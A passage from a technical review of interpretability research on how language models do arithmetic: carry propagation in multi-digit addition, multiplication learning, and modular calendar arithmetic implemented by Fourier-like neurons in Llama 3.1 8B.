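Most of the studies of language models so far used sums whose answers fit in one token. The model has to produce the whole answer in one step, so researchers know where to look for the calculation and can measure an intervention by its effect on a single logit. Using these sums also avoids a problem with longer answers, which a model writes from left to right even though the first digit can depend on a carry that starts in the last column.

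In a model with one token per digit, the columns of 4,587 + 3,416 add up to 7, 9, 9 and 13, from left to right. The units carry 1 to the tens, which makes the tens and then the hundreds carry too, so the answer is 8,003. If the first number were 4,583, the units would add up to 9 and nothing would carry, giving 7,999. Someone adding on paper works from the right and has each carry before it is needed, but the model outputs the leftmost digit first, and whether that digit should be 7 or 8 depends on the units, three columns away. Long chains like this are rare because an incoming carry makes a column carry only if the column's own digits add up to 9, which happens for one in ten random pairs of digits.

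### Small models of multi-digit addition

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. It saw 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so it could not have memorised the answers. The three heads do different jobs for each digit in the middle of the answer:

- One head adds the two digits in that column and ignores carries.
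- Another distinguishes whether the next column to the right carries, adds up to exactly 9, or does neither.
- The third detects whether the column after that carries.

Quirke and Barez think the MLP then looks up the right digit for each combination, but they did not test this. They tested each head by replacing its output with its average output. On sums without carries, this raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7 for the digit-adding head, but only to 0.08 for either of the others.

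Because the heads cover only two columns to the right, the model fails on longer cascades. Quirke and Barez's pseudocode for the model computes 4,587 + 3,416 as 7,003 instead of 8,003. The hundreds add up to 9 and the tens do not carry by themselves, so the pseudocode leaves the first digit at 7.

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) reproduced this model and found that it got 12,621 of a million test questions wrong. Training it on more cascades or giving it more heads did not solve the problem, but adding a second layer did. With extra cascades in the training data, their two-layer models for numbers of 5 to 13 digits got at most three questions in a million wrong.

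They explain the improvement with a rule that gives each column one of three states. A column carries if its digits add up to 10 or more, does not carry if they add up to 8 or less, and is uncertain if they add up to 9. An uncertain column takes the state of the column to its right. In the units column, 9 counts as no carry because there is no column to its right.

| Column of 4,587 + 3,416 | Sum | State on its own | Final state |
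|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 9 | Uncertain | Carries |
| Tens | 9 | Uncertain | Carries |
| Units | 13 | Carries | Carries |

The thousands digit is therefore 7 + 1 = 8. The rule gives the right answer for numbers of any length and can work from left to right.

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 of them got fewer than ten questions in a million wrong. Of those 29, 27 could add, and an automated search found components for every step of the rule in all 27, although different heads did the same job in different models. In one five-digit model with 152 components, keeping only the 48 that the search had identified preserved 94% of the accuracy, while keeping 48 random ones preserved none.

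In activation patching experiments on four models, changing only the carry that determines a digit changed that digit and no others. Several heads deliver each carry, so removing any one of them has little effect. The experiments do not show that any single head identifies the column that determines whether a carry arrives.

### One-digit lookahead in language models

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that pretrained models look only one column ahead and do not follow a chain of uncertain columns to its end. They studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, on sums of three-digit numbers. When the models were about to write the hundreds digit, linear probes for the units digit were right less than 24% of the time at every layer.

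Their proposed rule uses the sum of the next column to predict the carry. If that sum leaves two possibilities, the rule picks one at random. For two numbers, this happens only when the next column adds up to 9. Baeumel and colleagues tested the rule on 100 sums of each of five kinds and measured how often the first digit was right:

| Tens column | Units column | Example | Rule | Mistral | Gemma |
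|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Below 9 | Carries | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Above 9 | No carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Exactly 9 | Carries | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| Exactly 9 | No carry | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

The rule correctly identifies the hard cases, but both models do better on them than it predicts. A model with no information about the units column would average 50% across the two kinds of hard case, even if it always or never assumed a carry. Mistral averages 74% and Gemma about 84%, so both must have some of that information.

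The models' overall accuracy matches the rule's less closely than the published figures suggest. Two digits can have 19 different sums, and the rule has to guess only when the sum is 9, so Baeumel and colleagues calculate an accuracy of (18 + ½)/19, or 97.4%. On 5,000 addition problems, Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. But the calculation treats all 19 sums as equally likely, and 9 is the most common. With random digits, the rule should be right about 95% of the time, which is close to Mistral's score but below Gemma's.

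Adding more numbers makes the carry harder to predict. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and nine of the 37 possible column sums leave it uncertain. The models' accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts, but it was lower than predicted for sums of eight or more numbers.

Llama 3 8B, which writes a three-digit answer as one token, got all the hard three-digit sums in the table right. With six-digit numbers, it has to write the first three digits before the last three, and its accuracy dropped sharply on sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds into the first token. So Llama can handle a cascade of carries within a token but has trouble when the cascade crosses into an earlier token.

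### A noisy estimate of the carry

A newer account explains why models do better than chance on the hard cases. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B, a model with one token per digit, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the column sums to the right of the current digit, the potential is

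Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

For the first digit of 4,587 + 3,416, the potential is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.013 = 1.003, so the carry is 1. For 4,583 + 3,416, it is 0.999, so the carry is 0. A small error in the estimate would confuse the two. 4,507 + 3,416 should be much easier because its potential is 0.923. A strict one-digit lookahead would treat all three sums alike because the hundreds digits add up to 9 in each.

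Wen and colleagues found that errors were most common when the potential was near a whole number. A model with random noise of standard deviation 0.05 explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. For the two hard kinds of sum in the table, the same noise would give accuracies of about 69% with a carry and 76% without one. Mistral and Gemma scored between 71% and 86%, though they are different models and were adding only two numbers.

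Wen and colleagues also trained probes to read the column sum and the carry potential from Qwen's final layer, and calculated each digit from the two with 86.7% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 90.5% with the true column sum and to 96.0% with the true carry, so most of the errors came from the carry. They then pushed the final-layer state towards a higher or lower carry. The output digit changed as expected, and smaller pushes were enough when the state was already near a boundary. These experiments show that the final layer contains a graded carry signal that can affect the answer, but they don't show how earlier layers calculate that signal.

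Larger models have trouble with the same columns. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several leading 2025 models sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carries, meaning that it carried from a column that adds up to 9 or failed to carry from one that adds up to 10. Most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were misalignments rather than carrying errors; they added the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. GPT-5 did better when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, probably because its tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left and otherwise leaves a shorter token at the end.

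### Separate digits, separate carries

Baeumel and colleagues identified the groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B from sums without carries. They then ran 347 + 231 and replaced the activations of the units group with those from 347 + 415, where the units produce a carry. If the group also controlled the carry, the answer should change from 578 to 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the replacement changed the units digit but mostly did not add the carry to the tens digit. Other components probably handle carries, but Baeumel and colleagues did not find them.

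Digit groups appear in more than one model. In OLMo 2 7B, swapping a group's activations changed the answer to the intended number in 44% to 54% of additions, depending on the digit. The range for Llama 3 70B was 15% to 34%.

Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. When it was about to write the hundreds digit, it also had a large tens group in layers 28 to 31, which shrank in later layers. This fits the idea that the model briefly uses the tens column to estimate the carry.

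### Why multiplication is harder to learn

Multiplication is still difficult even if the model writes the units first. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer to multiply four-digit numbers. The models read and wrote the digits in reverse order, so every carry came from digits they had already written. With ordinary training, the model got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of complete products. A 12-layer model did no better.

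Each digit depends on many products of single digits. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units, the running total for digit k is

tₖ = (sum of aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k) + ⌊tₖ₋₁/10⌋.

The last digit of each column total tₖ is the answer digit, and the rest is carried to the next column. For 12 × 34, the totals are 2 × 4 = 8, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and 1 × 3 + 1 (the carry) = 4, which gives 408. The thousands digit of a product of two four-digit numbers depends on four digit products directly and on six more through carries. During ordinary training, the model learned the digits near both ends but never the four in the middle.

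The same small architecture reached 100% accuracy with a different training method, implicit chain of thought. Bai and colleagues began with training examples that included the intermediate steps, then removed those steps a few tokens at a time until only the question and answer remained. In the trained model, first-layer heads each attend to a pair of digits and store information about the pair at an earlier position. When the model writes a digit, second-layer heads retrieve the stored information about the pairs that digit depends on. Linear probes also recovered the running totals much more accurately from this model than from the one that had failed.

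To check this explanation, Bai and colleagues trained another model without intermediate steps, but also trained it to predict the running total from two of its second-layer heads. This model reached 99% accuracy, so a two-layer transformer can represent the solution, but ordinary training fails to find it.

It is unclear how general this failure is. Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion weights that reached 95% after ordinary fine-tuning. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the failure to writing digits in a single line. It reports that a network with only 321 weights can multiply when the digit products are on a two-dimensional grid, where each step needs only nearby values. The format also matters within a single line. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small multiplication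 model with a space before each answer digit represents the incoming carry at that space, with the carry's possible values arranged in a ring.

Fourier features appear in the successful model's representation of single digits. Bai and colleagues fitted a constant and waves of periods 10, 5 and 2 to three parts of the model. The median R² was 0.84 for the embeddings, 0.95 for the last MLP's output weights and 0.99 for the final hidden states. These fits use six adjustable numbers for ten digits, so even random values would give an R² of about 0.56 on average. The result for the hidden states is still very strong, but the one for the embeddings is less so. In the hidden states, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another, parallel to it. The model that failed had no obvious pattern like this. Bai and colleagues did not test whether removing the waves lowers accuracy, so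 it is unclear how much the multiplication depends on them.

### Do these toy models transfer better?

Small models of multi-digit addition are a better guide to where language models make mistakes than models of modular addition. They do the same task as language models, usually in the same left-to-right order, and the one-layer model's trouble with cascading carries also appears in much larger models.Modular addition has no carries between columns, so studying it could not have revealed this problem. But much of the similarity comes from the arithmetic itself, because any method that writes the first digit without enough information about later columns will fail on the same sums, whatever happens inside the model.

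The evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker. Toy and pretrained models both seem to handle digit sums partly separately from carries. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) describes small models that add digits in the first layer and handle carries in the second, and reports suggestive evidence of the same division in three language models with seven billion weights each. However, the accurate toy models resolve carries with an exact rule, while Qwen appears to use a noisy estimate. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their algorithm transfers, and they note that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a different method.

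Training data may explain part of this difference. Quirke and colleagues added rare cases, including long cascades, to 60% of their training examples. The longest cascades occur in about three of every 10,000 random ten-digit sums, and training on general text does little to push a model toward an exact rule for them.

Modular addition is still the better guide to how language models represent numbers, because it led researchers to look for the periodic features they later found. Training on multi-digit arithmetic can also encourage such features. Fu and colleagues found that sums over several tokens made residues easy to read. So far, neither kind of toy model predicts multiplication errors well. *Close enough?* (2026) applied the noisy-carry model to two-digit multiplication in Qwen3.5-2B and got an R² of −1.74, which is worse than predicting the average error rate every time.

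## Months, weekdays and hours in Llama 3.1

Counting forward in months is addition modulo 12. Six months after August is February because 8 + 6 = 14, which is 2 modulo 12. A language model could do this by rotating around a circle with twelve positions, much as the toy model of Nanda and colleagues adds modulo 113. Calendar questions therefore test more directly than ordinary sums whether the toy result carries over to pretrained models.

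Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found weekdays and months arranged in calendar order around circles in several language models, and suggested that the models might add with the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Feucht and colleagues tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B in May 2026 and found a different method. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 with the neurons it also uses for "6 + 8 =", and then converts 14 to February.

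### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for weekdays and 144 for months. Llama 3 8B ranked the right month above the other eleven in 143 cases, but ranked the right weekday first in only 29. Mistral 7B got 125 months and 31 weekdays right. GPT-2 also represents weekdays and months as circles, but it got only 8 weekdays and 10 months right, so a model can have these circular representations without being able to do the arithmetic.

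Engels and colleagues tested whether Llama and Mistral use the circle by changing the hidden state at the token that names the starting day. They moved the state to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state with one from a prompt about the other day. Later layers therefore get the starting day from the circle. But any method of addition requires the starting day, so the experiment does not show that the models add by rotating.

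Their evidence for rotation came from the last token. They took its states in layer 25 of Mistral and subtracted everything that the starting day or the offset (the number of days to add) could predict separately. The remaining states formed a clear circle ordered by the answer. A Clock or a Pizza would produce such a circle, but so would a model that found the answer in some other way and then stored it as a weekday.

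*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* argues that a circle can also arise without any arithmetic, from how often words appear together in text. In that paper, the circle of months persisted even after every sentence that mentioned two months was removed.

The positions between the days probably don't mean anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday in Mistral, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the state about as far. When Gupta and colleagues moved the state steadily round the circle in layer 2, the model's output hardly changed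 near each day and changed quickly in between. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states. This is some evidence against a continuous circle, but it does not rule out rotation, because adding whole days needs only seven positions.

### Errors at the end of the cycle

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B about months, weekdays and times on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles. For offsets within one cycle, it answered 82% of the month questions correctly, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. Nearly all of its errors were on questions where the answer passes the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. The last two columns of the table cover all offsets up to two cycles.

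| Task | Offsets up to one cycle | Offsets up to two cycles | Answer does not wrap | Answer wraps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.9% | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 97.0% | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |

On a circle of months, the step from December to January is like any other, so a model that added by rotating around the circle should be as accurate on "four months after November" as on "four months after January". Llama's errors suggest that it counts from a fixed starting point and is less accurate when the count goes past 12.

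The model is worse still when the question names the modulus. Feucht and colleagues tried prompts of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?" with numbers up to 200, and accuracy was low for most moduli, including 7, 12 and 24. They also tested these three moduli with sums no larger than those in the calendar questions, and the model still did worse than it had on those questions. Engels and colleagues had already found the same failure in Llama 3 8B and Mistral on prompts like "5 + 3 (mod 7)". If these models have a general procedure for modular addition, asking for it directly does not trigger it.

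### Finding the layer where the inputs combine

Feucht and colleagues used interchange interventions to find where the model adds. These are a form of activation patching that swaps only part of a state between two prompts. Suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April and the other asks for six months after October. If they swap only the part that holds the starting month, the model should answer December, two months after October.

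Nobody knows in advance which part of the state that is, so they trained a matrix R to find it, leaving the model's own weights fixed. The columns of R are a few perpendicular directions in the state. With h for the original state and h′ for the state from the other prompt, the intervention produces

h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh),

which replaces the state's coordinates along those directions and leaves everything else alone. Training adjusts R until the swaps produce the expected answers. A method that optimises for success could find directions that work only on its training examples, so they trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on 512 others, all from questions the model had answered correctly.

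They searched separately for the starting point, the offset and the answer at the last token, after every attention step and every MLP. In all four tasks, the results changed at the MLP in layer 18. The table shows how often the swaps produced the expected answer on the test pairs. The best subspaces had 8 to 16 dimensions, out of the state's 4,096.

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
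|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Just after this MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 points, so the MLP evidently combines the two inputs into an answer. In plain addition, the method separated the two numbers much less cleanly, so the model may do some of the combining earlier.

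Feucht and colleagues then looked for the circles of 7, 12 and 24 positions. They found one in layer after layer at the token for the starting day, month or hour, but did not reliably find one at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer could first be swapped.

By itself, this is fairly weak evidence against rotation. They searched only the five directions in which the states vary most. In Mistral, the answer's circle did not appear in the main directions until Engels and colleagues subtracted the influence of the inputs, and a circle of months could be hidden at layer 18 in the same way.

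### Moving a sum between tasks

Swaps between different tasks provide the stronger evidence. If the state after layer 18 holds the number 14 for both "6 + 8 =" and "six months after August", the two states should be interchangeable. Feucht and colleagues tested this by merging the answer subspaces they had learned for the two tasks and swapping the contents.

Copying the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer February. Across sums up to twice the cycle length, such swaps gave the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers the equivalent questions correctly without a swap. On month and weekday prompts, the model did not just output the copied number, so the later layers must have converted it.

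In the other direction, copying the state from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. Such copying never made the model more likely to name a month. Sums that lead to the same month also gave different numbers. For example, 9 and 21 both lead to September, but the model answered 9 in one case and 21 in the other. A model that had already added modulo 12 would have lost that difference, so this result is the most direct evidence against rotation around a circle of months.

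Swaps from months into addition gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. When the expected sum was 14, the swap raised the probability of both 14 and 114, and 114 sometimes ranked first. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for calendar questions, where the sums are small. The periods they found, from 2 to 100, are consistent with this. Like the circles in GPT-J, they all repeat after 100, so they cannot distinguish 14 from 114.

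When the model answered a month question wrongly, it had often added correctly and then named the wrong month. Copying the state from these questions into an addition prompt produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. For a question about twenty months after October, the correct sum is 30.

Weekdays fit less well. When the sum should have been 6, counting Monday as 1, the model answered 10 to the patched addition prompt, and its other sums were also four too high. It seems to treat Monday as 5. Feucht and colleagues predicted the swaps from addition into weekdays reasonably well with this numbering, but in a later experiment they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0, which they could not explain. The two numberings agree if only the last digit matters. Counting on from Monday as 5, Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the following Monday is 12, which end in 0, 1 and 2. The model relies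 mainly on periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, and these encode only the last digit.

### The 28 addition neurons

To find out how the MLP adds, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons whose output vectors point mostly into the subspace for the answer. They measured the share of each vector's length that lies within the subspace and set the cut-off at 0.4. For plain addition, only 28 neurons passed, about 0.2% of the layer. A random vector would score around 0.06, well below the cut-off, although the researchers chose the exact value by eye. The same test gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these except one hours neuron were among the 28.

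The neurons fall into six clusters, whose activity rises and falls with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 as the sum increases. To find the directions the neurons write in, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for every period up to 150. Each neuron's output vector matched the pair of probes with the same period as its activity. The clusters write in perpendicular directions, so each can change its own circle without affecting the others.

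Llama's neurons are gated, as the section on GPT-J described. Neuron *i* adds the vector

SiLU(gᵢ · h) × (uᵢ · h) × dᵢ

to the state, where gᵢ holds its gate weights, uᵢ its "up" weights and dᵢ its output vector. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The product lets a neuron multiply a signal from one input by a signal from the other.

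In one period-5 neuron, for example, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up weights respond when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Both conditions hold when the starting hour is 15 and the offset is 6, and their sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between the gate and up weights this way. In the others, both sets of weights respond to both inputs.

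This is the kind of multiplication that the angle-addition identities require and that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. It is clearest in the calendar tasks. In plain addition, all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both sets of weights, which makes their contribution harder to interpret.

### How 18 + 4 becomes 22

Feucht and colleagues illustrate the clusters by asking what time it will be four hours after 18:00. On a circle of period T, the number n is at an angle of 360n/T degrees. The table gives the sum of the angles for 18 and 4, leaving out full turns, and lists the numbers at that angle, up to 71, the largest sum in the hours task.

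| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | Numbers up to 71 at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 and so on |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32 and so on |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62 |
| 50 | 129.6° | 28.8° | 158.4° | 22 |

The six neurons in the period-5 cluster jointly produce the angle of the sum. Their output vectors point in different directions on the period-5 circle, and each neuron's activation sets the length of its vector. The six vectors add up to one that points at roughly 144 degrees. The clusters for periods 2, 10 and 20 produce their own angles for this question in the same way.

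The period-50 circle alone would be enough if its angles were exact, but as in GPT-J, the small circles help to tell neighbouring numbers apart. Two neurons handle period 2. One responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. When Feucht and colleagues set these two neurons to zero, the model gave less probability to the right answer on month questions and more to the neighbouring months.

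### Removing the 28 neurons, or all the others

They then set all 28 neurons to zero. In a second test, they kept these 28 and set every other neuron in the layer 18 MLP to zero. In a third, they reversed the sign of the 28 activations. The calendar results are for offsets within one cycle.

| Task | Full model | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in layer 18 | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.0% |
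| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 14.6% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 20.4% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 16.3% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to addition. All the other layers stayed intact in these tests, so the results do not show that the neurons could add without those layers. Without the 28 neurons, the model still got 37% of months right, compared with 8% for guessing, so other parts of the network must also help. When the MLP had only these 28 neurons, most of the new addition errors involved two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues think the cut-off probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

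The results also depend on the wording. On a question asking for the time of a flight some hours from now, the full model scored 39%. It scored 23% without the 28 neurons and 20% with only those neurons in the layer, so the rest of the MLP mattered just as much for that wording. Other wordings gave results closer to those in the table. On a question about a birthday, for example, accuracy fell from 51% to 34% without the 28 neurons and was 52% with only those neurons.

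### How much the circles explain

Feucht and colleagues tested whether later layers read the sum from the circles that the neurons write to, using probes they had trained on plain addition. In a question such as "What month is four months after March?", they moved the state on each circle from the position for 7 to the position for 6, and the model's answer shifted from July to June. Averaged over all prompts, this steering worked for months, weekdays, hours and addition, although the probes were not trained on calendar questions.

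The intervention worked only because the researchers also made the circles ten times their natural size. Even then, it mostly failed on "three months after January" but worked for most targets on "seven months after January". Other information in the state evidently competes with the circles. For this reason, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

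In a follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the month questions to sums of up to 96. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 36.3% of these correctly. Fine-tuning it on questions with sums up to 24 raised its accuracy on the full set to 71.9%. The circles for the sum at layer 18 became cleaner, but only those with periods suited to base 10. No circle of period 12 became dominant, even though the fine-tuning used only month questions.

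Todd and colleagues also trained a second version without using the right answers. They rewarded it only for placing the starting month and the offset closer to their ideal positions on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. It reached 73.3% accuracy, which supports the view that base-10 circles matter for the task. But when they copied the improved positions on those circles into the original model, its accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. Training on the circles had therefore also changed something outside them that the better answers depended on.

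It is also unclear how many models work like this, because Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B. When Juan and colleagues steered plain sums along wave-like directions, the intended number ranked first in 52% of cases in the same Llama model, but in only about 5% in Gemma 4 12B, which is no better than chance. Since Gemma's ordinary addition depends so little on these directions, it may well handle months differently.

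### From 14 to February

The last step, converting a sum such as 14 into February, is the least understood. Feucht and colleagues show that later layers do this, but they did not study how. The model could subtract 12, or it could have learned separately that 2, 14 and 26 all stand for February, but nobody has tested either explanation. Separate learning would fit the drop in accuracy from 100% for sums up to 12 to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36, since larger sums presumably appear less often in text.

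The circles of weekdays and months reappear after the conversion. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found them at layer 28 of the same model, ordered by the answer. When they moved the state along the weekday curve, the predicted day changed in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, whereas moving it in a straight line between two days made the prediction jump. The late circle therefore affects the output, but the model has already turned the sum into a day by that layer.

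The unexplained step limits how far one can rely on the shared adder. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that finding such a general circuit is a reason to expect correct answers on unfamiliar examples, as long as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit controls the output. For months, the second condition often fails, because the model can compute the right sum and still name the wrong month. Feucht and colleagues also tested only questions that count forwards. Finding the month four months before July, or the number of months from July to September, would require subtraction, and it is not known whether the model uses the same 28 neurons for that.

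## Whether heuristics and Fourier features describe the same mechanism

The 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B fit both competing descriptions of arithmetic in language models. Feucht and colleagues describe these neurons by the circles they write to, but some also follow rules that would suit a bag of heuristics, such as responding when two even numbers give an even sum. The same overlap appears in GPT-J and Pythia, where Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons and Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix. Either these models contain two mechanisms, or the two groups described the same one in different terms.

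### One rule in both vocabularies

Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when a sum s ends in 4 and 0 otherwise. As a heuristic, it follows the rule that s has residue 4 modulo 10. The same function is also a sum of waves:

[s ends in 4] = (1/10) × Σₖ cos(2πk(s − 4)/10), for k = 0 to 9.

When s ends in 4, all ten cosines equal 1 and the result is 1. For every other last digit, the cosines sum to 0. The term for k = 0 is a constant, and the terms for k and 10 − k are equal at every whole number, so the only periods are 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. For a sum ending in 5, the constant and these five waves add up to 1 + 1.618 + 0.618 − 0.618 − 1.618 − 1 = 0.

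The translation also works in reverse. A wave of period 10 is a weighted combination of ten residue rules, one for each last digit.

Not all five periods are necessary. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted has only three of them (10, 5 and 2). With those three, the formula gives 0.6 for sums ending in 4 and at most 0.22 for the rest, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.25 would still respond only to sums ending in 4. A neuron that reads a few circles can therefore look exactly like a residue rule.

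Among the numbers from 0 to 999, about 90% of the variation in the range rule "between 150 and 180" comes from waves with periods longer than 31, and only about 3% from waves with periods of 10 or less. Range neurons therefore supply mostly low frequencies, while residue neurons supply high ones. This matches the division between approximation and classification that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL.

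Some rules translate into far fewer waves than others:

| Rule for an answer from 0 to 999 | Waves it contains |
|---|---|
| Ends in 4 | Periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2 |
| Between 150 and 180 | Mostly periods longer than 31 |
| Has 5 in the tens place | Mostly periods from 100 down to 11, and none of the five in the first row |
| Is a multiple of 13 | Periods near 13, 6½, 4⅓ and so on |
| Equals 158 | Every period, in equal strength |

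Any heuristic can be written as a sum of waves, so the Fourier description is informative only if a few waves are enough. Describing a neuron for multiples of 13 takes periods that are not in the helix, and describing a neuron for a single answer takes every period.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that either waves or heuristic neurons could produce the ribbons and tori they found.

### Lookup tables and multiplied waves

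The two descriptions differ more clearly for neurons that combine both numbers. The Clock multiplies waves in a by waves in b of the same period. A lookup neuron that responds when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 instead multiplies two residue rules. Written as waves, that product contains every pairing of a wave in a with a wave in b, including pairs with different periods.

Over the hundred possible pairs of last digits, only a tenth of the lookup neuron's response, measured by squared values, lies in waves that depend only on a + b. But if ten such neurons are added together, one for each pair of digits whose sum ends in 5, the other waves cancel exactly, and the total responds equally to every pair whose sum ends in 5 and to no others. A lookup table and a Clock can therefore produce the same total even though their neurons look entirely different.

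A group of lookup neurons could also produce the helix for a + b in GPT-J, so the helix does not show that the model multiplies sines and cosines. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to look at how the neurons respond to pairs of numbers. The clearest evidence of that kind so far comes from Llama's gated neurons in the calendar tasks.

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a more decisive test in small networks trained on modular addition and subtraction. It arranges the MLP's activations for all pairs of numbers in a grid and splits the grid into two-dimensional waves. Keeping only the average and five of these waves preserved the networks' solution, and the networks needed those five to perform well.

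The closest equivalent in GPT-J is the set of waves Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to neuron inputs, which kept about 75% of the performance. The missing quarter may come from non-periodic rules or from waves that the formula left out, such as those in a − b or with other periods.

### Patchy rules

A model that rotates numbers around a circle should handle all final digits equally well, because adding 1 to either number always turns the result by the same angle. Separately learned rules could work better for some digits than for others. Some heuristic neurons are uneven in this way, such as one illustrated by Nikankin and colleagues that responds to most prompts with an even first number but not to "226 − 68 =". Kantamneni and Tegmark report that all three of their models have more trouble with larger numbers, although a number's position on a small circle does not depend on its size.

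Patchiness in one neuron is weak evidence against a shared algorithm, though. Single neurons in the toy models are inaccurate too, and their errors cancel. A patchy rule can also be written as a sum of Fourier waves. If a neuron misses a random fifth of the sums ending in 4, about 80% of its strength stays in the constant and the same five waves, and the other 20% spreads thinly over the remaining waves.

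The two accounts differ on whether that small remainder affects the answer. The toy network of Nanda and colleagues worked without it. The missing quarter in GPT-J suggests that it matters more there, though the caveat about missing waves still applies.

Unevenness can also follow a pattern. Du and colleagues found it much easier to change a final digit of 9 to its neighbour on the circle than to the digit opposite, which is better explained by a circular representation than by an arbitrary set of rules.

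### Pairs and lengths the model has not seen

A model that answers correctly on pairs it didn't see in training can't be relying only on a stored answer for each pair, but it could still be using heuristics, because a lookup neuron for 6 and 9 works for 36 + 59 and for any other pair with those last digits.

A sharper test would exclude from training every pair of numbers in which one ends in 6 and the other in 9. A network that uses rotation could compute the missing case from what it learned on other digit pairs, while a network that uses a lookup table would have no entry for it. The test would require training a model from scratch, because general text almost certainly contains every digit pair.

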